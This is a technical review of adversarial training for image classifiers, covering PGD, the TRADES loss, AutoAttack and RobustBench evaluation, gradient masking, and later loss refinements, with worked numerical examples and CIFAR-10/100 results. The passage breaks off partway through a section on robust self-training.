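# Refinements to adversarial training and their reported gains in l_p-ball robustness

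## Standard adversarial training and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed set of classes. Anyone who can compute how the network's output depends on its input can usually make it misclassify an image by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, the most successful countermeasure so far, the developer keeps generating adversarial examples against the network during training and teaches it to classify them correctly. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the idea in 2014, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave it the form that later work treats as standard.

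Standard adversarial training greatly improves robustness, but the trained network still misclassifies more than half of attacked images. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, an ordinarily trained network correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images (its clean accuracy) and 0.0% of attacked ones (its robust accuracy). Mądry's adversarially trained network scores 87.14% and 44.04%, and the top entry in April 2026 scored 93.68% and 73.71%. Most of the work between these two results refines the 2017 method with new losses, more data, larger networks, or remedies for overfitting. Many of these refinements came with claimed gains of a few percentage points, but changing the attack can raise or lower measured robust accuracy by about as much.

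### The l_p ball

An image is a list of numbers x, and a perturbation is a list δ of the same length that the attacker adds to it. The perturbation counts as slight if x + δ lies in the l_p ball of radius ε around x, which contains all inputs whose distance from x, measured in the l_p norm, is at most ε. The two relevant norms here are l_∞ and l_2. The l_∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute value among its entries, so an l_∞ ball limits how much each pixel value can change but allows all of them to change at once. The l_2 norm is the Euclidean length, so an l_2 ball limits the combined size of the changes across all pixels.

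A classifier with two features shows how l_∞ and l_2 budgets differ. Suppose it scores an input by taking the dot product with the weights w = (2, −1) and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. For x = (0.3, 0.1) the score is 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. An attacker with an l_∞ budget of 0.2 lowers the first feature by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2. The input becomes (0.1, 0.3), the score falls to −0.1, and the classifier no longer answers "positive". With an l_2 budget of 0.2, the attacker's best option is to move the input directly against w, by roughly (−0.18, +0.09). The score is then about 0.05, so the answer is still "positive".

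In general, the l_∞ attacker can lower a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights (here 0.2 × 3 = 0.6), and the l_2 attacker by ε times the Euclidean length of w (here 0.2 × √5 ≈ 0.45). A radius can therefore be interpreted only if its norm is known, and the gap between the two attacks widens with the number of inputs. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting every one of them by 8/255, the usual l_∞ radius for such images, gives a perturbation of Euclidean length about 1.74, while the usual l_2 radius is 0.5. The same arithmetic suggests that invisible changes can do so much harm because thousands of small shifts add up.

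Researchers pick radii small enough that the true class of the image should not change. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) call robustness within these small l_p balls necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker might also shift an image's colours or distort it spatially, and such changes can fall outside the ball.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network gives the correct class less probability. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

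```
min over θ of  E [ max over δ in S of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

E is the average over images x with their correct labels y, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, here an l_p ball around zero. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, the network is guaranteed to withstand every allowed perturbation of that image, including those no attack has tried. However, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many local maxima.

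The substitute is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting from a point x(0) in the ball, it repeats

```
x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]
```

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, α is the step size, and Π moves any value that has left the ball back to its edge. Each step shifts every pixel value by α in whichever direction raises the loss. (That is the l_∞ version. For l_2 balls the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.)

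The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is large, a network trained on FGSM examples overfits to the restricted set of images the attack produces and has no robustness to PGD. As evidence that PGD is a reliable attack, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around each of several test images. The local maxima it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher maxima, though they granted that isolated ones might exist.

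In their recipe, the radius is 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and PGD takes seven steps of size 2. Each training step begins by picking a random point in the ball around each image in the batch. For example, a pixel value of 100 can range from 92 to 108 and might start at 97. If its gradient stays positive, the value rises to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth step would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108, where it stays for the seventh step. PGD updates all 3,072 values in the image this way at the same time. The program then performs an ordinary weight update on the altered images instead of the originals.

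This last step needs justification because the altered images depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, implies that the gradient taken at the true inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. Its conditions do not quite hold here, because the networks contain non-smooth parts and PGD only approximates the maximum. In practice, the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

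An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. The adversarial step needs eight of each, seven for the attack and one for the update, so it takes about eight times as much computation. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019), which introduced the TRADES loss, puts the typical slowdown at more than tenfold; its own training method uses ten attack steps.

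Most reported gains are for the CIFAR-10 dataset with an l_∞ ball of radius 8/255, which is the 8 from above after pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, all 32 × 32 pixels, so one percentage point is 100 test images. Mądry and colleagues used a residual network widened tenfold, which reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy to 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in training, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD (PGD-20).

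### Why a measured figure is an upper bound

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly at every point of the ball. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. A successful attack proves that the network errs somewhere in the ball, but when an attack fails, a better search might still find such an error. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and stronger attacks give tighter bounds. Certification methods give lower bounds by proving that certain images are safe, but these bounds are often far too low, and RobustBench does not use them.

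Attacks called PGD-20 can differ in strength. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) describe two versions in use in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Mądry's takes steps of 0.007 from a random start, and Zhang's takes steps of 0.003 from the original image. On a network that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had first trained adversarially on a larger dataset, accuracy is 57.4% under Mądry's version and 58.2% under Zhang's. When Hendrycks's group ran PGD with a thousand restarts on a tenth of the test set, the same network's accuracy fell to 52.9%.

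Weak attack settings inflate measured robust accuracy by a few points, but gradient masking can account for all of it. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient at an image does not point toward the nearest adversarial examples. PGD then fails to find them, so the network looks robust.

Scaling up a network's logits, the scores its last layer gives to each class, can be enough to make PGD fail. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, that class gets a probability of 0.98, and the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) still has a nonzero gradient. Multiplying all logits by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, so its robustness stays the same. But the probability now rounds to 1 and the gradient to zero, so PGD does not move. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial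 Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the effect on a real network by dividing its logits by a constant, after which plain PGD found adversarial examples it had missed. On another published defence, PGD left 89.48% robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% with a different loss.

Gradient masking was widespread when adversarial training took its standard form. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The masking came from operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded during backpropagation. They also listed symptoms of masking, such as one-step attacks beating multi-step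 ones, attacks without gradient access beating those with it, and unlimited perturbations not always fooling the network. Mądry's adversarial training showed none of these symptoms and still classified 47% of test images correctly under attack.

Despite published warnings, researchers still evaluate some defenses with attacks that are too weak. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that the defense's loss surface was so spiky that naive gradient steps were unlikely to find adversarial examples, a problem that two existing tests would have revealed.

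### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to address badly tuned evaluations. It combines four attacks with all settings fixed in advance, so evaluators don't have to choose a step size and can't pick one that makes a defense look more robust than it is.

1. The first is Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step of twice the radius and halves the step at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving it resumes from the best point found.
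2. The second runs Auto-PGD on another loss, which divides the lead of the correct class by a gap between top-ranked logits. In the simplest form, logits of 10, 6 and 2 give −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and multiplying them all by 100 changes nothing, which removes the masking trick described above. AutoAttack uses a version that aims at a chosen wrong class and tries nine such classes in turn.
3. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, again for nine target classes, and then checks whether it fits in the ball.
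4. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all. It changes the image by random search, looking only at the network's output scores, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks in the ensemble. The attacks differ because gradient masking that stops one often fails to stop another. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one.

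RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field, applies AutoAttack to every entry under common rules. A network qualifies only if its gradients are generally non-zero, its output involves no randomness, and it runs no optimisation loop at test time. These three conditions match the three causes of masking almost one for one, but Croce and colleagues acknowledge that they would also exclude a randomised defence that really worked. Entrants must also publish a paper and hand over the trained network, though the maintainers may list an entry provisionally without the network. The radii are fixed at 8/255 in l_∞ and 0.5 in l_2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in l_∞ for the much larger ImageNet. A separate column marks networks that learned from extra data, meaning real images beyond the benchmark's own training set.

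AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack result and a "best known" value, the lowest accuracy under any valid attack, including adaptive attacks designed for the particular defence. The two agree for most entries, but the gap can be large. One network has 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack. That case led the maintainers to add an automatic warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Another entry falls from 71.28% to 64.20% because adversarial examples made against the network it was built from also work against it. A third has the highest AutoAttack figure on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 list, 75.28%, but ranks second because the ranking uses the best known value, which a tailored attack lowered to 73.10%.

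### The Mądry baseline

Almost every refinement measures itself against Mądry's network, so its numbers deserve some care. The group released a trained CIFAR-10 model in December 2017 and invited attacks on it through a public page, *cifar10 challenge* (2017). This is how the released model has fared:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.55% | *cifar10 challenge* |
| PGD-20 | 47.04% | *cifar10 challenge* |
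| PGD-20 with 10 random restarts | 45.21% | *cifar10 challenge* |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack (August 2018) | 44.71% | *cifar10 challenge* |
| AutoAttack | 44.04% | Croce and Hein |

In the TRADES paper, Zhang and colleagues use 47.04% as the baseline. They pair it with a clean accuracy of 87.30%, which comes from Mądry's paper. The released model's clean accuracy is 87.14%, so the row probably combines two sources. Carmon and colleagues instead list 45.8%, the PGD-20 figure from Mądry's paper, and leave the column for their own, stronger PGD attack blank in that row. The two baselines most likely describe two training runs of the same recipe.

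Three of AutoAttack's four attacks, each run alone, leave this network with similar robust accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28% and 44.75%, while Square Attack is much weaker and leaves 53.10%. The lowest robust accuracy listed for this network on RobustBench is still 44.04%. Years of stronger attacks have therefore lowered the first PGD-20 result by three points, which is decent support for the conjecture that PGD comes close to the worst case, at least on a network that does not mask its gradients. Three points is also as large as the gains reported for some later methods. Two papers could report results that far apart for the same weights if one used PGD-20 and the other used AutoAttack.

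## The TRADES loss and its penalty for unstable predictions

Mądry's method trains only on attacked images, and its loss has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* introduced TRADES, which keeps the ordinary loss on the original image and adds a penalty that grows with how far an attack can move the network's prediction. A weight β on the penalty sets this trade-off. On CIFAR-10, the TRADES network has about nine points more robust accuracy than Mądry's under both PGD-20 and AutoAttack. Many later methods start from the TRADES loss.

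### Natural error and boundary error

The theory behind TRADES covers two classes, y = −1 and y = +1. The network outputs a single score f(x) and answers with its sign, so f(x)·y is positive when the answer is correct. The theory uses these error rates:

```
natural error  = Pr[ f(x)·y ≤ 0 ]
boundary error = Pr[ f(x)·y > 0, and some x' in the ball has f(x)·f(x') ≤ 0 ]
robust error   = Pr[ some x' in the ball has f(x')·y ≤ 0 ]
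```

A robust error can arise in two ways. Either the network already misclassifies the original image, which lies in its own ball, or it classifies the original correctly and some other point of the ball gets a score of the opposite sign. No image falls under both descriptions, so

```
robust error = natural error + boundary error
```

The same split applies to ten classes. Mądry's released CIFAR-10 network has a natural error of 12.86% and a robust error of at least 55.96% under AutoAttack, so boundary error accounts for at least 43 percentage points. Most of its failures under attack are on images that it classifies correctly when unperturbed but that lie too close to a decision boundary.

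Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in strips of width ε whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, labels every strip correctly, so its natural error is 0. But every point is within ε of a neighbouring strip, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can flip every answer. Its boundary error is therefore 1, and so is its robust error. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 1/2, but it has no boundary for an attacker to cross, so its boundary error is 0 and its robust error is 1/2.

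This example shows that a trade-off can exist, but it is little evidence of one for images. The attacker moves inputs into strips where the true label is different. The Bayes classifier labels the altered inputs correctly, but the definition still counts its answers as errors. The usual CIFAR-10 radii are meant to be too small to change the true label. If they are, a perfect image classifier could have no natural error and no boundary error, and the trade-off in trained networks would have to come from something else, such as too little data or the loss itself.

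### The upper bound and what practice leaves out

Training cannot minimise an error count directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives no gradient. The standard remedy is a surrogate loss φ, which is large for wrong answers and falls gradually as answers improve. One example is the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). The theory requires φ to be classification-calibrated, which roughly means that minimising its average also leads to the most accurate classifier. For any such loss with φ(0) ≥ 1, and any λ > 0, Zhang and colleagues prove that

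```
robust error − R*  ≤  ψ⁻¹( E φ(f(x)·y) − φ* )  +  E [ max over x' in the ball of  φ( f(x)·f(x') / λ ) ]
```

R* is the lowest natural error any classifier can reach, φ* is the lowest average surrogate loss, and ψ is a function that depends only on φ (for the hinge loss, ψ(t) = t).

The ψ⁻¹ term bounds the excess natural error and comes from earlier work on calibrated losses. The term with the maximum bounds the boundary error. If an image lies within ε of the decision boundary, some x' in its ball makes f(x)·f(x') zero or negative, and φ is then at least 1. Each boundary error therefore adds at least 1 to the sum being averaged, so the average is at least as large as the boundary error. This term compares the network's outputs at x and x' and does not use the label y.

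The bound is tight in the worst case. For any gap between 0 and 1 on the left-hand side, there are a data distribution, a classifier and a λ that bring the two sides arbitrarily close, so no smaller bound of this kind can hold for every distribution. The bound could still be loose for a particular network on real images. Zhang and colleagues tested it on an easy task, telling handwritten 1s from 3s, and found that the two sides differed by only 0.006 to 0.007. They took this as confirmation, but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was about twice the error.

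Several parts of the theory do not survive in the algorithm that people run:

- Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ and leave it to λ to absorb the effect.
- The theorems cover two classes. For ten, the method replaces the product of two scores with a loss between two lists of class probabilities, and 1/λ moves from inside the loss to a multiplier in front of it. The paper itself calls this extension a heuristic.
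- The bound needs the true maximum over the ball. PGD usually finds something lower, so the computed value may fall below the error it should bound.
- An average over the training images replaces the expectation over all images.

TRADES therefore comes with no guarantee for a real network, and the case for it rests on experiments.

### The loss and the training loop

Write p(x) for the list of class probabilities that the network gives to image x, and p_y(x) for the probability of the correct class. With β = 1/λ, TRADES solves

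```
min over θ of  E [ −log p_y(x)  +  β · max over x' in the ball of  KL( p(x) ‖ p(x') ) ]

where  KL( p ‖ q ) = Σ_j  p_j · log( p_j / q_j )
```

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. It is not symmetric, and the paper and its code order the arguments differently. In the paper's notation, the second argument of a loss is the target, so its formula, read literally, makes the attacked prediction the target, giving KL(p(x') ‖ p(x)). The code makes the clean prediction the target, as does the version in Torchattacks, a public library of attacks. The formula above follows the code. According to the paper, one can swap the two arguments.

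For example, suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, the clean prediction is (0.7, 0.3), and the attack changes it to (0.4, 0.6). With β = 6,

```
accuracy term:   −log 0.7                                     ≈ 0.36
KL divergence:   0.7 · log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.6)      ≈ 0.18
TRADES loss:     0.36 + 6 × 0.18                              ≈ 1.46
standard loss:   −log 0.4                                     ≈ 0.92
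```

The logarithms are natural, and the total uses unrounded values. Reversing the KL divergence would make the total 1.51. About three quarters of the TRADES loss comes from the penalty for the unstable prediction. The standard adversarial training loss depends only on the adversarial prediction of 0.4.

Now suppose that the clean prediction is also (0.4, 0.6), so the network is wrong with or without an attack. The standard loss is still 0.92, but the TRADES loss falls from 1.46 to 0.92 because the attack no longer changes the prediction. At β = 6, the TRADES loss is therefore lower for an image that the network always gets wrong than for one that it gets wrong only under attack. In this example, the order reverses when β is below about 3. As β grows without limit, minimising the two-class objective tends towards the extreme case, the constant classifier of the strip example.

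For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, the training loop does the following:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Take ten PGD steps of size 0.007, within an l_∞ ball of radius 0.031, that increase the KL divergence between the clean and the attacked prediction.
3. Update the weights once, using the accuracy term on the original images and the KL term on the pairs.

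The noise is only about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255, but the attack could not start without it. At the original image the two predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, so PGD would not move. After a small random push the gradient is tiny but nonzero, and because PGD uses only its sign, the first step already has full length. Mądry's attack doesn't have this problem because it increases the loss against the label, and that loss normally has a nonzero gradient at the original image.

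Neither the attack nor the penalty needs a label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images, a property that Carmon and colleagues later used.

### Results on CIFAR-10

To see what β does, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, with a range of values. Robust accuracy here is under PGD-20:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
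| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up steadily more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 added 18 points of robust accuracy and removed 4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 4 to 5 added 0.4 points of robust accuracy and removed 1.2 points of clean accuracy. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, increasing β over the same range raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

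The main result uses WRN-34-10, a Wide ResNet of depth 34 and width multiplier 10. With β = 6, the network reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry's network. With β = 1, it reached 88.64% and 49.14%, both higher than for Mądry's network. TRADES therefore seems to do more than exchange clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

The β = 6 network is also one of the most heavily attacked in the field, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues released it with an open invitation and kept a public table of the results. A selection:

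| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| C&W, as run in the original paper | 81.24% |
| PGD-20 | 56.61% |
| PGD with 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| FAB (June 2019) | 53.44% |
| MultiTargeted (October 2019) | 53.07% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% |
| EWR-PGD (December 2020) | 52.92% |

Running PGD for fifty times as many steps lowered robust accuracy by only 0.18 points, while attacks with a different objective lowered it by more than three. A long PGD run that has stopped making progress is therefore poor evidence that a network is robust, because the attack may have been maximising the wrong objective.

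The TRADES network's accuracy was 3.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. Mądry's network lost almost as much, so the TRADES lead shrank only from 9.6 points to 9.0. TRADES has a very slight advantage in this comparison because its radius, according to RobustBench, was 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255. More importantly, different groups trained the two networks, so the nine-point lead reflects the whole training recipe, not just the loss.

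TRADES also won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, ahead of 1,994 other submissions. The contest used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and attackers could see only the labels each model predicted. The organisers ran the five best submissions from the attack track against each model and measured the smallest l_2 perturbation that fooled it. The average for TRADES was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up. This is good evidence of robustness against attackers who can't see inside the network, but attackers with full access can fool a model more easily.

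### Runs that only look robust

TRADES sometimes produces networks that only appear robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, changing only the random seed between runs. A normal run had 24.41% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another run had 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack caused most of this drop, reducing accuracy to 12.15% by itself. Its greater success than PGD suggests gradient masking.

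Li and colleagues then trained ten networks for each of several settings and counted a network as a failure if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. At their default learning rate of 0.1, all ten networks failed with β = 1, whatever the batch size. With β = 3, ten, seven and none failed at batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512, respectively. With β = 6, only one failed, at the smallest batch size. Lower learning rates also reduced the number of failures.

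They attribute the failures to the KL penalty. Standard adversarial training moves the prediction on an attacked image towards a fixed label, whereas the KL term moves two predictions towards each other, and both depend on the weights. A network can reduce that term by becoming stable, or by making its gradients so erratic that the attack can no longer find a prediction far from the clean one. In the failed runs, accuracy on attacked training images rose suddenly and at times exceeded accuracy on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack is working. Some runs recovered without intervention. For the others, Li and colleagues propose adding Gaussian noise to the inputs whenever a measure of the attack's convergence passes a threshold.

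Adversarial logit pairing, an older method, fell out of use because of the same masking problem. Zhang and colleagues had distinguished TRADES from it because TRADES uses a calibrated loss rather than logit pairing's plain Euclidean distance, but calibration evidently does not prevent masking.

The released β = 6 network seems to be unaffected by masking. The lowest accuracy in its table comes from a gradient attack, and no attack has reduced its accuracy below 52.92%. The β = 1 network's 49.14% is less certain, because its published white-box results all come from gradient attacks and masking was most common at β = 1 on CIFAR-100. Attacks transferred from another network left it at 70.14%, so they were weaker than PGD, as one would expect without masking, but transferred attacks are a weak test.

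### Changing the definition of robust error

In the strip example, the Bayes classifier has a robust error of 1 although it is right about every altered input. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, which appeared at ICML, argue that a milder version of this flaw affects adversarial training in general. Write t(x) for the true probabilities of the classes given image x. They may be less than certain, as with a blurry animal that could be a cat or a dog. The standard robust error and their replacement, which they call the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, differ in one symbol:

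```
standard:  E [ max over x' in the ball of  KL( t(x)  ‖ p(x') ) ]
SCORE:     E [ max over x' in the ball of  KL( t(x') ‖ p(x') ) ]
```

Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 at one image and 0.8 at another image inside its ball. The standard error is smallest when the network predicts the centre's true probability at both images, which is 0.9 if the first image is the centre and 0.8 if the second is. The best compromise is too smooth and matches the true probability at neither image, so even a classifier that outputs the true probabilities does not minimise the standard error. SCORE is zero for that classifier and for the Bayes classifier in the strip example.

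Minimising SCORE directly would require the gradient of the true probabilities with respect to the pixels. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate it and found the estimates too noisy to use. They got around this by measuring the gap between predictions with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality, which the KL divergence does not. Then

```
| standard error − C |  ≤  SCORE  ≤  standard error + C
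```

with both errors measured in D. The constant C is the average, over images, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball, and it does not depend on the network. Lowering the standard error thus lowers a ceiling on SCORE. The left-hand inequality also contains a warning: once the standard error is below C, lowering it further raises the floor under SCORE, because the network is becoming smoother than the truth.

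Training with pure distances worked poorly. Under ten-step PGD, a ResNet-18 trained with the l_1 distance never exceeded 47.76% accuracy at any learning rate tried, compared with 53.02% for the KL divergence. The theory also covers increasing convex functions of a distance, such as the squared Euclidean distance, which reached 54.63%. For the predictions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.18, almost the same as the KL divergence. They differ more in extreme cases. If an attack turns (0.99, 0.01) into (0.01, 0.99), the KL divergence is about 4.5 and has no upper limit as the predictions get more confident, while the squared distance is 1.9 and can never exceed 2.

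The AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, with an l_∞ radius of 8/255, are as follows:

| Training setup | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | squared | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | squared | 83.50% | 49.44% |
| WRN-28-10, TRADES, 1 million generated images | KL | 85.97% | 60.73% |
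| WRN-28-10, TRADES, 1 million generated images | squared, β = 4 | 88.10% | 61.51% |
| WRN-70-16, TRADES, 1 million generated images | KL | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| WRN-70-16, TRADES, 1 million generated images | squared, β = 4 | 88.57% | 63.74% |

The ResNet-18 results are averages over five runs. Squared error adds one point of robust accuracy to standard adversarial training. It adds 0.3 points to TRADES, about the size of the variation between runs, along with two points of clean accuracy. In these results, where one group trained both methods, ordinary TRADES is only 0.75 points above standard adversarial training, far less than nine.

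The KL rows for the larger networks come from earlier work by Rebuffi and colleagues, who trained for twice as many epochs with batches twice as large. This makes the gains from squared error more impressive, but most of the clean gain appears only when β is lowered. On WRN-28-10 with β = 6, squared error gives 86.64% clean and 60.78% robust accuracy, barely better than the KL row. Lowering β from 6 to 2 raises clean accuracy by 2.6 points and reduces robust accuracy by 0.65, a far better trade-off than in the sweep that Zhang and colleagues ran on a small network without added images.

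It's hard to say how much of this the new definition explains, because nobody can compute C for real images. If the true probabilities hardly change within a ball of radius 8/255, then C is close to zero and the two definitions nearly coincide. Pang and colleagues reply that an image's most likely class can stay fixed while its probabilities shift, which is true but leaves the size of the shift unknown. They also accept that a trade-off remains in practice and attribute it to limited training data. Whether or not the theory is right, the change of loss requires no extra computation and mainly improves clean accuracy.

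### Taking the KL divergence apart

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, keep the KL divergence as their starting point and look at the gradients it produces. Their paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2024, proves that these are exactly the gradients of a sum of two simpler losses. Write g_jk(x) for the gap between the logits of classes j and k at image x. Then the KL term in TRADES trains the network in the same way as

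```
¼ · Σ_jk  w_jk · ( g_jk(x) − g_jk(x') )²   −   Σ_j  p_j(x) · log p_j(x')

with weights  w_jk = p_j(x) · p_k(x)
```

The squared part compares the gap between each pair of logits before and after the attack. The logarithmic part is a cross-entropy loss that uses the clean prediction as a soft label and trains the attacked prediction. The equivalence holds only if the weights and the soft label are treated as constants and gradients from the squared part flow only to the clean prediction.

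Cui and colleagues let the squared part train the attacked prediction as well. They also replaced weights based on the network's prediction for one image with weights based on its average prediction for all images of the true class, because a single prediction may be badly wrong. Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for bird. The dog-bird pair then gets a weight of 0.07 and the cat-bird pair only 0.02, so the loss does more to stabilise a comparison that doesn't involve the correct class. If the average prediction for cats is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights become 0.03 for dog-bird and 0.06 for cat-bird.

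Experiments on CIFAR-100 separate the two changes, using a strengthened TRADES on WRN-34-10 as the baseline. Rewriting its KL loss in the decoupled form left robust accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged at 30.20%, as the proof implies. Letting the squared part train both predictions raised it to 30.42%. Adding the class averages raised it to 31.91% and clean accuracy from 62.69% to 65.76%, so most of the gain comes from the averages. The small effect of the first change makes sense, because both parts of the loss were already active in adversarial training. The one-sided gradient matters more in knowledge distillation, where a small network learns from a fixed larger one and the squared part drops out entirely.

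The average predictions also need smoothing, so Cui and colleagues make them less confident by dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 before computing the averages. With a temperature of 1, robust accuracy is still 31.35%, but clean accuracy drops to 59.99%, below the KL baseline.

The cleanest comparison on CIFAR-10 is with Wang and colleagues, who trained a WRN-28-10 on 20 million generated images. Cui and colleagues reused their code and settings and replaced only the KL loss. On RobustBench, robust accuracy rose from 67.31% to 67.73%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16%. The robust gain is 42 of the 10,000 test images. Cui and colleagues report an average of 67.75% over three runs, so the result doesn't depend on one favorable seed. The gain is still small, and Pang and colleagues saw repeated runs of the same kind of network differ by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Without generated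 images, the new loss gives 57.09% robust accuracy on WRN-34-10, 0.92 points above the previous method that Cui and colleagues compare it with.

The evidence for the new loss is somewhat stronger on CIFAR-100. With the same WRN-28-10 and 50 million generated images, it reaches 39.18% robust accuracy on RobustBench, against 38.83% for Wang's network, and clean accuracy also rises, from 72.58% to 73.85%. Averaging over a class may matter more when there are 100 classes to confuse and the network's prediction for any one image is less reliable. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a smoother weight function, meant to ease training on classes to which the soft labels already give high probability.

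## Robust self-training with unlabelled images

Robust self-training keeps the TRADES loss but adds 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier predicts labels for the added images, and the robust network then trains on those predictions. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* reported 62.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, seven points above TRADES, with clean accuracy almost five points higher. The idea came from a statistical model in which robustness requires far more examples than accuracy does, but no more labels.

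### The Gaussian model

When a wide residual network goes through standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it ends up classifying nearly all of its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether the dataset is simply too small. They studied the question in a model with two classes and d input values:

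```
y = +1 or −1, with equal probability
x = y·μ + σ·(independent standard normal noise in each of the d values)
```

The positive class is centred at an unknown vector μ and the negative class at −μ. The natural way to estimate μ from n labelled examples is to average y·x over them. A linear classifier then uses this average, θ, as its weights and predicts the label to be the sign of θ·x.

As in the two-feature example at the start, an l_∞ attacker can lower a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖θ‖₁. The error rates therefore have exact formulas, where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t:

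```
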